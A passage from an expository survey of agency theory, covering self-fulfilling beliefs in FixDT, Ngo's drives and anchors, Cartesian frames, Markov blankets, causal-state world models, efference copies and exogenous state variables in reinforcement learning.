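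The machine's initial choice matters. If it had picked 0.5 for both lamps, both hypotheses would have predicted two fair coins, and no result could have distinguished them.

### Motors the machine can't learn to use

Now give the machine a different motor:

f(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (2x − 1)³

Beliefs of 0, 1/2 and 1 still produce matching results, but at other beliefs this motor lights the lamp with a probability closer to 1/2. At a belief of 90 percent, it lights the lamp only 76 percent of the time. If the machine were certain that the left lamp was its own, it could light the lamp by being certain that it would light. If it has any doubt, so that w is below 1, the equation for x has only one solution, 1/2. At that belief both hypotheses predict that the two lamps will behave like fair coins, so the doubt never goes away and the machine never learns that its motor works.

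A motor that copies the belief exactly, with f(x) = x, has the same problem. Any doubt about who controls the lamp pulls the belief towards 1/2, and the motor doesn't push it back towards 0 or 1. The fixed points 0 and 1 attract with the exaggerating motor, repel with the motor that plays beliefs down, and do neither with the copying motor.

Demski's motor with a threshold of 3/4 can be learned indirectly. When w is 1/2, the machine's model assigns a probability of only 1/2 to its controlling each lamp, so its belief that a given lamp will light can't exceed 0.75. The motor needs a belief above 0.75, so it stays off, and the only accurate belief is 0.25 for each lamp. With the motor off, *right is mine* implies that the right lamp will stay dark. As soon as the coin lights the right lamp, the machine can rule out that hypothesis and infer that the left lamp is its own. From then on, it can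 light the left lamp at will.

### Beliefs that never face a test

Demski's general worry is that agents observe events, not probabilities. When something happens, an agent can reward the hypotheses that were pulling the probability p towards that result and penalise those pulling it away. If a hypothesis rules out a good fixed point and the agent settles on a bad one, the agent may never get evidence against the hypothesis.

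Even a modest weight on a pessimistic hypothesis can keep an agent from reaching an attracting fixed point. In the sugar pill example, suppose the patient's true hypothesis is the curve 3p² − 2p³, and they also give some weight to a pessimistic hypothesis that halves whatever probability they start with. If the pessimistic hypothesis has 10 percent of the weight, the patient can settle on 0.94. The pill then works about 99 percent of the time, and the pessimistic hypothesis, which predicted 47 percent, soon loses its weight. If it has more than 20 percent, the patient can settle only on 0. The pill then fails, as both hypotheses predicted, so the pessimistic one keeps its weight.

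Demski compares this to a known weakness in using betting markets to make decisions. Someone who wants to block an option can bet heavily that it would turn out badly. The organisers then choose something else and refund the bets, so nobody tests the claim. Cooperation can fail in the same way. Two FixDT agents that believe their choices are correlated can both pick a fixed point where they cooperate. If they believe their choices are unrelated, they defect, and nothing that happens afterwards contradicts that belief.

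Demski argues that an agent that can learn only attracting fixed points has a problem, because those may be terrible while the repelling ones are wonderful. This answers a doubt, raised with the lamp example, about whether that limit matters. For example, a news network might forecast bank runs, with about 5 percent more runs always happening than it forecasts. A forecast of no runs would be accurate if the network could keep it at exactly zero, but honest correction keeps pushing any higher forecast up.

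Another reader argued that no agent learns about every option. For example, nobody will ever find out whether a handstand under the full moon, with a burning banknote between the toes, would bring about utopia, and nobody blames decision theory for that. Demski accepted the comparison and said that these difficulties may be "just the way it is". The lamp example suggests that the comparison understates the problem, because the handstand is an absurd long shot, whereas the machine with the second motor fails to discover that it has a motor at all.

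The same reader suggested finding repelling points by exploration. If an agent's beliefs get pushed outwards from every side of some region, there must be a fixed point inside it, and an agent that settles there will see the rival hypotheses make mistakes. Demski replied that an agent following the epistemic constraint can't confirm a fixed point it didn't already believe in, and that hypotheses which hold it at a repelling point don't reliably gain credit for doing so.

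Both are partly right for the motor that plays beliefs down. If the machine broke the epistemic constraint once and forecast that the left lamp would certainly be on, the lamp would light, and *left is mine* would gain weight because the chance of this was only 50 percent under *right is mine*. But unless that weight reached certainty, 1/2 would remain the only accurate belief. The machine could therefore learn that it has a motor, but could use it only by breaking the constraint each time.

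Engineers can avoid the problem by building better motors. Demski considers one that shifts the agent's probabilities towards good outcomes before acting on them, so that only the best actions are fixed points. But this motor needs information about which outcomes are good, and the more it shifts the probabilities, the more the choice of action depends on the motor rather than the agent. The cube-root motor avoids this drawback because it exaggerates in both directions and needs no information about value. Nobody can redesign the public's response to the news, but the network could cut its forecasts by 10 percent to calm depositors. Demski objects that the lowered forecasts would no longer be calibrated probabilities, and that viewers who noticed the cut would undo it.

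### Goals as optimistic beliefs

Active inference, in which agents act to make their predictions come true, builds in this kind of optimism. In *Why should any body have a self?*, Hohwy and Michael give the example of someone who moves a source of sound to where they expect it to be. Over a longer period, a person whose model includes a lot of classical music might move to Vienna. On this view, a goal is a belief that stays at an artificially high probability whatever the evidence. Since the agent doesn't revise the belief, it has to act to make the belief true.

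Richard Ngo (2026), in *Agents as webs of beliefs*, likes the idea that goals and actions are both beliefs, but uses a small example to show what goes wrong if the goals are fixed. A runner has a race next month and believes the following:

- The probability of winning after training is 0.36.
- The probability of winning without training is 0.04.
- The probability of training is 0.25.

The overall probability of winning is therefore 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. The belief about training is self-fulfilling, while the two beliefs about winning rest on evidence.

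We can represent the runner's goal by fixing the probability of winning at 0.28. The beliefs are consistent again if the probability of training rises to 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.28. This change is in the right direction, but a runner who wants to win and has no reason to avoid training should train for certain.

Ngo calls the 0.75 an artefact of the runner's earlier belief about whether they would train. It is also the probability that the runner trained, given that they won, which is 0.25 × 0.36 / 0.12. If the earlier belief had been 0.5 instead of 0.25, the same calculation would give 0.9. The runner is making the mistake that Douglas and colleagues found in predictors that choose moves by how probable those moves are, given a win.

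A different target doesn't help much. Only a target of 0.36 makes the runner certain to train, and whoever sets it must already have worked out the best achievable result. A target of 0.5 is worse, because the runner has only a 0.36 chance of winning even if they are certain to train. To make their beliefs consistent, they would have to believe something false, such as that training works better than it does. An agent with many such goals would spread errors through the rest of its model.

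### Drives and anchors

Ngo's remedy is to replace the fixed belief with a *drive*, a force that pulls the probability of a desired outcome upwards without setting it to a particular value. *Anchors*, which come from evidence, hold empirical beliefs in place. The agent's beliefs settle where the forces balance.

Suppose each anchor resists like a spring. The drive pulls on the belief in winning and, through it, on the beliefs that support it. The belief that training leads to a win moves only a little before its anchor stops it. The belief that the runner will train has no anchor, since any value would make itself true, so even a weak drive eventually moves it to 1. If the spring's stiffness is 100 times the strength of the drive, the runner ends up certain to train and puts the chance of winning at 0.37, slightly more than the evidence supports. If it is 10,000 times the strength, the estimate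 is 0.3601.

Drives can also oppose each other. If the runner dislikes training, another drive pulls down the belief that they will train. Training raises the chance of winning by 0.32, so, ignoring the slight stretching, the runner trains if the dislike is less than 0.32 times as strong as the drive to win. Halving both drives doesn't change this choice, but it halves the distortion of the runner's other beliefs. Ngo therefore describes a fully rational agent as the limit in which all drives shrink towards zero in proportion, and suggests defining its utility function by the choices it makes in that limit. The idea of arbitrarily small drives comes from a researcher known as Davidad. In the version with springs, weaker drives make the runner's beliefs more accurate but slower to change, and Ngo notes that the speed at which changes spread may be a serious constraint.

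These forces act within what Ngo calls a *belief web*, which makes only local adjustments. Each belief is usually consistent with its neighbours, but the whole web need not be. FixDT, by contrast, has to find every fixed point of the agent's beliefs and compare their expected utilities. Ngo objects that this requires an enormous search and brings back the five-and-ten problem.

Ngo's account also separates judging that an action is best from expecting to do it. Someone may be sure that they should work on their dissertation tonight, but this judgement is only one influence on their prediction of what they will do, along with habits, memories and their picture of themselves. Ngo thinks this explains why people procrastinate, and why a former alcoholic might build an identity around being sober, which strengthens the self-fulfilling prediction that they will stay sober. Other theories of habit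 and self-control can also explain these cases, so the cases don't yet give much support to belief webs in particular.

Ngo also raises the most serious difficulty, which is that a web that only adjusts locally may get stuck in a poor equilibrium. This happens to the patient with the sugar pill if they start out expecting it to fail. An agent using FixDT would compare a belief of 0 with a belief of 1 and choose 1. A drive has to raise the patient's belief gradually, and between 0 and 1/2 the actual chance of a cure is lower than the belief, so the evidence pulls the belief back down. To get past the hardest point, near 0.21, the drive would have to hold the belief almost 10 percentage points above what the evidence supports. In the limit where the drive is vanishingly small, the agent's beliefs stay accurate, but it can't escape the poor equilibrium.

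Ngo tentatively answers that a web might explore a hypothetical without interference from its current beliefs, then gradually shift probability towards it. A reader suggested that a web with many more dimensions than its problems would always have some room to move towards a better equilibrium, but a larger web also has more ways to get trapped.

Belief webs also seem to reason like evidential agents, as Ngo acknowledges. Suppose training has no effect on winning, and the two are correlated in the runner's figures only because talented people train more and win more. The drive to win would still strengthen the runner's belief that they will train, so they would train without improving their chances.

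### Growing to fit a self-model

In Hohwy and Michael's account, the self is made up of hidden causes such as character traits, desires and standing beliefs. These causes include the person's own model of them, because that model shapes what the person does next. This raises a related question about what could make a self-model accurate or inaccurate if it helps to produce the behaviour it predicts.

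On this account, people come to fit the models they hold. Infants begin by modelling other people, as agents who want things and choose sensible ways to get them, and then use this model to decide what to copy. At about 18 months, a child who watches an adult try and fail to close a drawer tends to copy the intended action rather than the failed movement. The child imitates agents as the model represents them and so becomes more like them, which means the model also predicts the child better.

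Adults more often interpret a baby's cries as anger if the baby is a boy, and children tend to grow into such expectations. People who hear that they are generous may try to live up to it. Hohwy and Michael's most striking example is a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. Experimenters showed the right hemisphere an instruction to get up and leave the room. When they asked the left hemisphere for an explanation, the patient said it was to get a soda, and then got one.

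In FixDT's terms, a self-model of this kind has reached an attracting fixed point, because the person and those around them keep pulling the person's behaviour back towards it. But nobody has compared the possible fixed points and picked the best one. For example, a child whom everyone treats as angry may become an angry person and accurately model themselves as one.

Hohwy and Michael argue that people can still be wrong about themselves. Someone who believes that they dislike atonal music, but keeps going to Schönberg concerts, will keep making bad predictions. They could avoid this by moving to Wyoming, where they might never get the chance to go. But to move for that reason, they would first have to recognise that they go whenever they can, which their self-model had left out. Other people also have evidence about them and can dispute what they say about themselves.

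The studies of infants are good evidence that children copy goals from an early age, but they don't measure whether copying goals makes children's models of themselves more accurate. The soda example is an anecdote about one patient. The mechanism can also only work for traits that respond to expectations, such as kindness, since a child who expects to be kind may become kinder. Children can't make themselves taller by expecting to be tall, so they have to learn their height by measuring it.

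## Formal boundaries between agent and environment

In FixDT, an agent's actions are among its beliefs. Some theorists instead describe the boundary between agent and environment directly, as a mathematical object that they can define, measure and redraw.

### A table of choices

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) starts with a set of possible worlds, each a complete course of events. A *Cartesian frame* adds a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function from each pair of options to the resulting world. If both sets are finite, the frame can be written as a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each way the environment could be, and a world in each cell. Game theorists use similar tables, but with payoffs in the cells.

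In Garrabrant's first example, the agent takes an umbrella (u) or doesn't (n), and the weather brings rain (r) or sun (s):

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

A property of the world, such as "it rains", is the set of worlds in which it holds. The agent can *ensure* a property if some row lies entirely inside that set, and can *prevent* it if some row lies entirely outside. A property is *controllable* if the agent can do both. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It doesn't control the rain, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

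A property is *observable* if the agent can make its choice depend on whether the property holds. This requires that, for any two rows, the table has a row that matches the first wherever the property holds and the second wherever it doesn't. To observe rain, this agent would need a row for "umbrella only if it rains", which the table lacks. The agent can observe only trivial properties, which hold in every world or in none.

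If the agent can look out of the window before deciding, it gains two rows:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

Rain is now observable. The agent now also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, since the two always match in the third row and never match in the fourth. People would normally call carrying the umbrella an action and matching the weather a policy built from it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* deliberately gives neither description priority.

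### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

Garrabrant proves that if a frame has at least one column, no property is both controllable and observable. If the agent controls a property S, it has one row where S always holds and another where S never holds. If S were also observable, the agent would have a row that matched the "never" row wherever S held and the "always" row wherever it didn't. In any column of that row, S would hold if and only if it didn't hold, which is a contradiction. A frame with no columns has no cell where this contradiction could arise, and every property is trivially both.

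The theorem separates controllable properties from observable ones, but many properties are neither. For example, even with a window, the agent can't control or observe "there is rain and I have an umbrella". It can't control this property because it can prevent it but not ensure it. It can't observe the property because, when it rains, whether the property holds depends on the agent's own choice.

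The definition of "observable" also has odd consequences, because it means that the agent's options can depend on a fact, which is different from having information about it. A bystander with only one row can observe everything, because it trivially carries out every conditional plan. An all-powerful agent, with a row for every world and a single column, can observe nothing beyond the trivial. Garrabrant adds a third column to the umbrella table, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent can then "observe" the meteor, although the agent doesn't exist in that world, and it controls nothing, because no row guarantees an umbrella. Deleting the meteor's column, an operation called *assuming*, restores the agent's control.

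### Many frames on one set of worlds

The machine with two lamps has four possible worlds in any second, since each lamp can be on or off. If the motor is the agent and the coin is the environment, the table has two rows and two columns. Swapping the rows and columns makes the coin the agent. If the agent includes both the motor and the coin, the table has four rows and one column, and if it includes neither, the table has one row and four columns. All of these are valid frames on the same four worlds, and nothing in the worlds is a reason to prefer one frame over another.

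Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a philosophical paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, use this freedom to describe agents inside other agents. For example, a corporation is the agent in one frame, while in another its sales department is the agent and its finance department is part of the environment. The same mathematics also describes one agent at two times, because an agent has fewer rows after committing to a course of action.

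Two frames can be compared through *morphisms*. Suppose a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway discovers a country road. A morphism from the old frame to the new one translates each option in the old frame into an option in the new frame, and each state of the new environment back into a state of the old one. Combining an old option with the translated state must give the same world as combining the translated option with the new state. Roughly, a morphism exists when the agent in the new frame can do anything the agent in the old frame could.

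What an agent can observe also depends on which details the theorist includes in the description of each world. If the worlds in the first umbrella table record only the weather, both rows become "rain, sun". The agent's choice then makes no difference, so the agent can trivially observe the rain, even though it has no new way of getting information about the weather.

Like Levi and Spohn, Garrabrant takes the ability to choose as basic, and his frames contain no probability that the agent will choose a particular row. This avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, because the table includes the outcome of taking the ten even if the agent never takes it. But someone has to fill in that row, and in Newcomb's problem the comparison between the agent's options depends on how the columns are defined. If the columns are "the closed box is full" and "the closed box is empty", taking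 both boxes is better in each column. If they are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", then in the first column taking only the closed box wins a million dollars and taking both wins a thousand. Both tables contain the same four worlds, but the choice of columns determines what the agent's choice leaves unchanged, which is the point in dispute in Newcomb's problem.

### Markov blankets

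A theorist might hope to find the boundary in the statistics of the world instead of choosing it. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside it statistically independent of what is outside. If μ stands for the inside, η for the outside and b for the blanket, then

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

Suppose a cell floats in fluid that contains food half the time. A receptor on its surface detects the presence or absence of food with 90 percent accuracy, and a chemical switch inside the cell copies the receptor's signal with 90 percent accuracy. Someone who knows only that the switch is on should put the chance of food at 82 percent. Someone who knows that the receptor is signalling food should put it at 90 percent, and learning the state of the switch wouldn't change that estimate, so the receptor is a blanket between the switch and the food.

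The term "Markov blanket" comes from Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Friston uses blankets to define the boundaries of living things. *Knowing one's place* divides a blanket into *sensory* states, which carry influence from the outside to the inside, and *active* states, which carry influence from the inside to the outside. The inside doesn't affect sensory states, and the outside doesn't affect active states. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* explains that a brain's blanket consists of sensory receptors and muscles. A bacillus's blanket consists of the cell membrane and protein filaments.

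Friston's *free energy principle* also claims that systems held together by short-range forces should generally have a blanket, and that the inside of a system with a blanket can be described as approximately inferring the state of the outside. The switch in the cell, for instance, would represent an 82 percent chance of food. Some researchers treat having a blanket as part of being a separate thing. *Multiscale integration* calls the blanket an "evidential or existential boundary", and *The Markov blankets of life* extends the idea to blankets made up of smaller blankets. In engineering, *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) includes the partition among the conditions that identify an agent within a larger system.

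### Objections to blankets

According to *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026), a computational study of chemical patterns, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that writing on the free energy principle confuses statistical independence with separation of influence. Pearl's Markov blanket is a pattern of independence in a probability distribution, while Friston's also restricts what can influence what.

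Two toy systems show that the inside and outside can be independent given the boundary's current state even when one directly influences the other, and dependent even when neither does. In one, the outside is a fresh coin toss every second, and the inside copies the previous toss. The inside and outside are independent at any moment, so even an empty blanket separates them, but the outside's current state completely determines the inside's next state. In the other, the boundary is a fresh coin toss every second, and both the inside and the outside copy its previous state. Neither ever influences the other, but they always match, and knowing the boundary's current state doesn't make them independent.

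The first system also shows that a blanket alone doesn't make the inside a model of the outside, because the inside carries no information about the current toss, so inference needs further assumptions. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined Friston's 2013 mathematics. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, counted seven observations in the critique and replied that some were correct but "none confound the FEP". They concentrate on which groups of states *solenoidal* flow, a circulating motion that leaves the long-run probabilities unchanged, may couple, and on the difference between exact and approximate inference. The principle may hold with the right conditions on these couplings, but a theorist then has to check those conditions as well as the blanket before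 describing a system as inferring anything.

Raja and colleagues made a broader objection in 2021, which they called the "Markov blanket trick". If a theorist can impose a blanket on a system after the fact, they can redescribe any dynamics as inference, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Raja and colleagues also argued that some interesting systems have no blanket, so the principle can't cover them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts that this second argument is valid but rejects the premise that such systems lack blankets. It cites work showing that, as systems gain more dimensions, the probability of finding a blanket between their parts approaches 1. That work uses "soft" blankets, which let some influence through, and an index that measures how far a blanket departs from a strict one, with zero for a perfect blanket.

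This reply answers the complaint that blankets are too rare, but it strengthens the complaint about the trick. If almost every large system contains soft blankets, finding one is little evidence that there is an agent inside. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a theory of agency based on how organisms maintain themselves, concludes more cautiously that having a blanket doesn't make a system alive or an agent. It uses blankets only to redescribe systems it has already identified as agents on other grounds.

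### Measuring leaks in each direction

Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, proposes a blanket that may leak and has a direction. Critch divides the state of the world at each moment into the *viscera* V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. The active boundary is the part of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, and the passive boundary is the part that the environment mainly controls. Two quantities measure how well the boundary separates the viscera from the environment:

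infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

A prime marks the state one step later, and I is *mutual information*, the number of bits of information one variable carries about another when the variables after the bar are already known. Infiltration is the information the environment carries about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state already carries. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. Critch combines the values over time, for example by taking their average or maximum.

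These measures give sensible results for both toy systems. When the inside copies the previous outside toss, infiltration is one bit a second, the maximum for a single coin. When both sides copy the boundary, infiltration and exfiltration are zero, because the measures compare each state with what came just before it.

They also handle partial leaks. Suppose the lamp machine has a light sensor that reports the coin's previous toss, and one bit of its memory normally copies the sensor. One time in ten, a wiring fault lets the coin's current toss set the memory bit instead. Infiltration is then about 0.05 bits a second, so the machine is still nearly separate from the coin. A model that ignored the fault would predict the memory bit correctly 95 percent of the time.

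Critch defines a living system as one whose boundary and viscera make decisions that maintain this arrangement. A *decision rule* predicts the next V and A from the present V, A and P, and it can fit the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. A system can still open its boundary by its own decision. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary if each opens according to its own decision rule. Unlike Friston, Critch thinks such systems exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise.

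The result of any measurement depends on which histories the theorist considers. Suppose a house has all its windows open in a place where the weather never changes. Infiltration is zero because the environment doesn't vary, but the first storm would show that there was no barrier. Finding out whether a boundary is robust requires considering conditions that may never have occurred, or changing the environment and seeing what happens inside.

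### The least a model has to remember

In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) start with the actions and observations already labelled. They ask how much memory an environment model, an agent model and a joint model each need.

Their method is to group histories that lead to the same predictions. For an environment model, two histories h and h′ belong together if

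P(future observations | future actions, h) = P(future observations | future actions, h′)

for every possible sequence of future actions. Each group is a *causal state*, and a model that remembers only the current causal state is the smallest that still predicts perfectly. The agent model groups histories by the actions that would follow each sequence of observations. The joint model groups them by the actions and observations that will actually follow.

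The answers can differ even for a simple system. When the lamp machine's motor alternates, its environment model needs only one state, because the command determines the left lamp and each coin flip is independent of earlier ones. Its agent model needs two states, because the next command depends on the last one. The joint model also needs two.

### Hold or reset

Baltieri and colleagues give an example in which the difference is infinite. The environment contains a hidden bit. The agent can *reset* the bit, which sets it by a fair coin toss, or *hold* it, which leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability, say 20 percent.

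Suppose the agent resets and reads 1. The odds that the bit is 1 are now 4 to 1. Each time the agent holds and reads 1 again, the odds multiply by 4, rising to 16 to 1, then 64 to 1, and so on without limit. Each reading of 0 divides them by 4. The chance of reading 1 on the next hold is 68 percent at odds of 4 to 1, 76.5 percent at 16 to 1, and 79.1 percent at 64 to 1. Because each value of the odds gives a different prediction, a model that must be exact for every sequence of actions needs infinitely many states.

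Now suppose a particular agent follows a fixed routine. It resets, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more. Then it starts again. Its agent model needs three states, one for each step of the routine, and the joint model needs only five:

| Situation | Next action | Chance the bit is now 1 | Chance the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine about to start | Reset | Doesn't matter | 50% |
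| Read 1 after the reset | Hold | 80% | 68% |
| Read 0 after the reset | Hold | 20% | 32% |
| Read 1, then 1 | Hold | 94% | 76% |
| Read 0, then 1 | Hold | 50% | 50% |

The agent never holds for long enough to build up more evidence, and each reset makes the old evidence irrelevant.

A joint model also gives an environment model, restricted to the actions this agent might take, because dividing P(a, o | h) by P(a | h) gives P(o | h, a). If the agent never takes action a after history h, the ratio is 0/0, as it was in the five-and-ten problem. Baltieri and colleagues have the model return a failure symbol in this case, and only that symbol from then on. They prove that the restricted environment model needs at most one more state than the joint model, to represent failure, and in the example it needs six states.

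### What the smaller model can't answer

In exchange for this saving, the restricted model can't predict the results of actions the agent never takes. Suppose someone offers the agent a prize for identifying the hidden bit. A good plan would be to hold for 20 readings and then guess. But if the agent uses the restricted model to evaluate this plan, it gets a failure symbol by the third hold at the latest. So although the model describes the agent's present routine perfectly, the agent can't use it to find a better one.

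This failure is at least explicit, whereas the agent that took 5 dollars filled the same gap with a false belief that the 10 dollars were worth nothing. A neural network that learns from recordings of the routine has no failure symbol unless an engineer adds one, so it will probably give some answer about a third hold even though no recording contains a third hold. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact model learned this way may represent how the environment interacts with one policy, rather than how it responds to arbitrary actions.

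Exploration would fill the gap, but an exact restricted model would again need infinitely many states. If the agent has any chance of choosing the other action at each step, even one in a million, every sequence of holds and resets becomes possible, and the model must cover them all.

The need for infinitely many levels of belief matters less in practice. A model that capped the odds at 64 to 1 in either direction would need only seven levels, and its forecast of the next reading would usually be within about one percentage point of the exact one. However, its belief would shift too quickly after a run of misleading readings. A designer can therefore use a finite model that covers more than one routine, but has to decide which hypothetical actions are worth the extra memory.

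### Splitting a model into modules

Even a finite environment model can be too large to use. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) study how to split such a model into parts. They work with *transducers*, machines with internal memory that turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. An environment model is a transducer that turns actions into observations.

Two transducers are easy to combine. The second takes the first one's inputs and outputs as its inputs, and the combined memory has a state for every pair of their states. For example, a single model of an agent's position on a 10-by-10 grid needs 100 states. One transducer can instead track the horizontal position and another the vertical, with 10 states each, because moving left or right doesn't affect the vertical position. Each can then update its beliefs using only the part of the history that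 is relevant to it.

Boyd and colleagues try to reverse this process, starting with the large model and recovering the parts. They rely on the fact that outputs can't depend on inputs that haven't arrived yet. In a system without feedback, this means

P(past outputs | all inputs) = P(past outputs | past inputs)

Suppose lamp B always copies lamp A one second later, and A follows a fair coin. The equation holds if A is the input and B the output, but fails if the roles are swapped, because B's next state always matches A's present one. Influence must therefore run from A to B. Boyd and colleagues define a measure of such violations, called *acausality*, that can be computed from the visible signals alone. They use it to look for the wiring with the fewest violations. A related measure, *intransducibility*, applies when the hidden variables are also available.

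This method can divide an environment into parts, such as the waves and the other surfers around someone on a surfboard. It can't yet separate the surfer from that environment, because the equation applies only if past outputs don't influence future inputs, and an agent's observations do influence its later actions. Boyd and colleagues leave networks with feedback for future work.

### Whether the boundary is found, and whether it can move

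The formalisms divide the work between theorist and data in different ways:

| Formalism | What the theorist supplies | What the formalism then determines |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian frames | The options on each side and the resulting worlds | What the agent can control and observe |
| Markov blankets | The variables and their joint probabilities | Which sets of variables separate others |
| Directed blankets | A division of the world's state into V, A, P and E | How much leaks across it |
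| Causal-state models | Labels for actions and observations | How much each model must remember |

Only ordinary Markov blankets can be said to identify the boundary, and they usually identify too many candidates. A blanket is also a fixed set of variables, which is a problem for anything that moves. Suppose the variables describe squares of a beach, and a crab may walk left or right. Different squares surround the crab depending on which way it walks, so no fixed set of squares is its surface in both cases. Variables that follow the crab, such as the pressure on its shell, avoid this problem, but choosing them requires already knowing what counts as the crab. Critch's definition allows such variables, because V, A, P and E can be any functions of the whole state of the world that together describe it completely and without overlap.

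Cartesian frames are the most flexible, since a theorist can move any decision from the agent to the environment by building another table. Critch points out that an agent might draw its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same program as it does. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both copies would then be a single agent, which could choose mutual cooperation. The agent would still need to recognise which other programs were the same as its own. In causal-state models, the division between actions and observations stays fixed, but the memory each side needs changes with the agent's policy.

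None of these methods can always identify which lamp belongs to the lamp machine. Suppose the motor now chooses at random too, and the machine has only a recording of the two lamps. The lamps in the recording look like two fair coins, and swapping them would not change its statistics. If the machine also has a record of its motor commands, it will see that they always match the left lamp. But the same match would appear if a hidden timer drove both the commands and the lamp. To rule that out, the machine has to issue commands that the timer doesn't determine and see whether the lamp still follows them.

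## Learning which parts of the world are controllable

Animals run a test of this kind whenever they move. An animal sends a command to its muscles, its senses detect a change, and its nervous system has to work out how much of the change the command caused. In 1950 the German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that it does this with an *efference copy*, a duplicate of the motor command that goes to the sensory system and predicts the effects of the movement. The animal then attributes any sensation the prediction doesn't cover to the outside world.

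### Subtracting one's own movements

*A History of Corollary Discharge* describes the puzzle behind the proposal. If the scene in front of a fly drifts right, a reflex turns the fly right too, which keeps its view steady. This is useful when a gust of wind pushes the fly left. But a fly that turns left voluntarily sees the same drift, so the reflex should turn it back, but this doesn't happen.

In von Holst and Mittelstaedt's account, a fly that turns left at 30 degrees a second predicts that the scene will drift right at the same speed. If it does, the difference between the predicted and actual drift is zero, and the reflex has nothing to correct. If a gust adds another 10 degrees a second, the difference is 10, and the fly corrects for the gust alone. They called the input that an animal causes itself *reafference* and the input that comes from outside *exafference*. According to *Reafference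 and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, they presented their approach as a complete reversal of the usual one, which started from a stimulus and followed it to a response.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested a simpler explanation, that the fly switches the reflex off when it moves voluntarily. They rotated a fly's head 180 degrees about its long axis, which swapped left and right in its view, and fixed it there with wax. If the reflex had been off, the fly should have moved normally, but it circled continuously in whichever direction it had started to turn. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* reports that the fly moved almost normally in darkness, so the operation itself hadn't impaired its movement.

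The circling could be explained by the fly subtracting a prediction. When it turns left, its reversed eyes signal a drift of 30 degrees a second to the left, the copy predicts 30 to the right, and subtracting the prediction leaves 60 to the left. The reflex then turns the fly further left, which increases the error. However, a reflex with reversed eyes would produce circling even without a copy, so the experiment shows only that the reflex stays on during voluntary movement. The evidence for the copy is that a normal fly can turn freely even though the reflex is on.

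Kim, Fenk and colleagues found that during rapid turns in flight, a fruit fly's motor system sends a silencing signal to one of the visual neurons that drive the reflex. They then recorded from nine types of these neurons in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system* (2016). Silencing a neuron is closer to switching the reflex off for a moment than to subtracting an exact prediction. *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers* says that the neural basis of the efference copy is still largely unknown.

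The best-known effect in people is that they find it hard to tickle themselves. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert studied this in 1999 with two robots. A volunteer moved one robot's arm with the left hand, and the other robot copied the movement by stroking the volunteer's right palm with a piece of foam. Volunteers rated these strokes as less tickly than strokes a robot made by itself. The experimenters then delayed the copied movement by up to 300 milliseconds, or rotated its direction by up to 90 degrees. The ratings rose as the delay or rotation increased, although the volunteers were still causing every stroke.

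The brain therefore seems to discount a touch according to how well it matches a prediction, not who caused it. A weakness of this method is that it attributes any error in the prediction to the world. It also relies on a model of what each command does, which the animal must have inherited or learned. A machine that starts with only a record of commands and sensations has to find out which sensations depend on the commands.

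### What the division saves

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a precise version of this problem. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the state of the world into a controllable part c and an exogenous part x. Writing c′ and x′ for their values one step later, the division is valid if

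P(c′, x′ | c, x, a) = P(x′ | x) × P(c′ | c, x, a)

The exogenous part changes on its own, whatever the agent does. The controllable part may depend on everything. For a delivery van, x could be the weather and c the van's position, and a snowstorm may slow the van although the van can't affect the snowstorm. (This is a looser sense of "controllable" than in Cartesian frames, where the agent must be able to guarantee a property and to rule it out.)

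Suppose the controllable part has 50 states, the exogenous part has 1,000, and the agent has 4 actions. The world then has 50,000 states, and a table with the probability of every next state after every state and action has 50,000 × 4 × 50,000 entries, or 10 billion. With the division, the exogenous part needs 1,000 × 1,000 entries, or 1 million. The size of the other table depends on whether x affects c:

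| Model | Entries |
|---|---|
| One undivided table | 10 billion |
| Two tables, with x affecting c | 11 million |
| Two tables, with neither part affecting the other | 1.01 million |

Most of the saving comes from the division. Assuming full independence reduces the total by another factor of 11, but that is a much stronger assumption, and it is false for the van.

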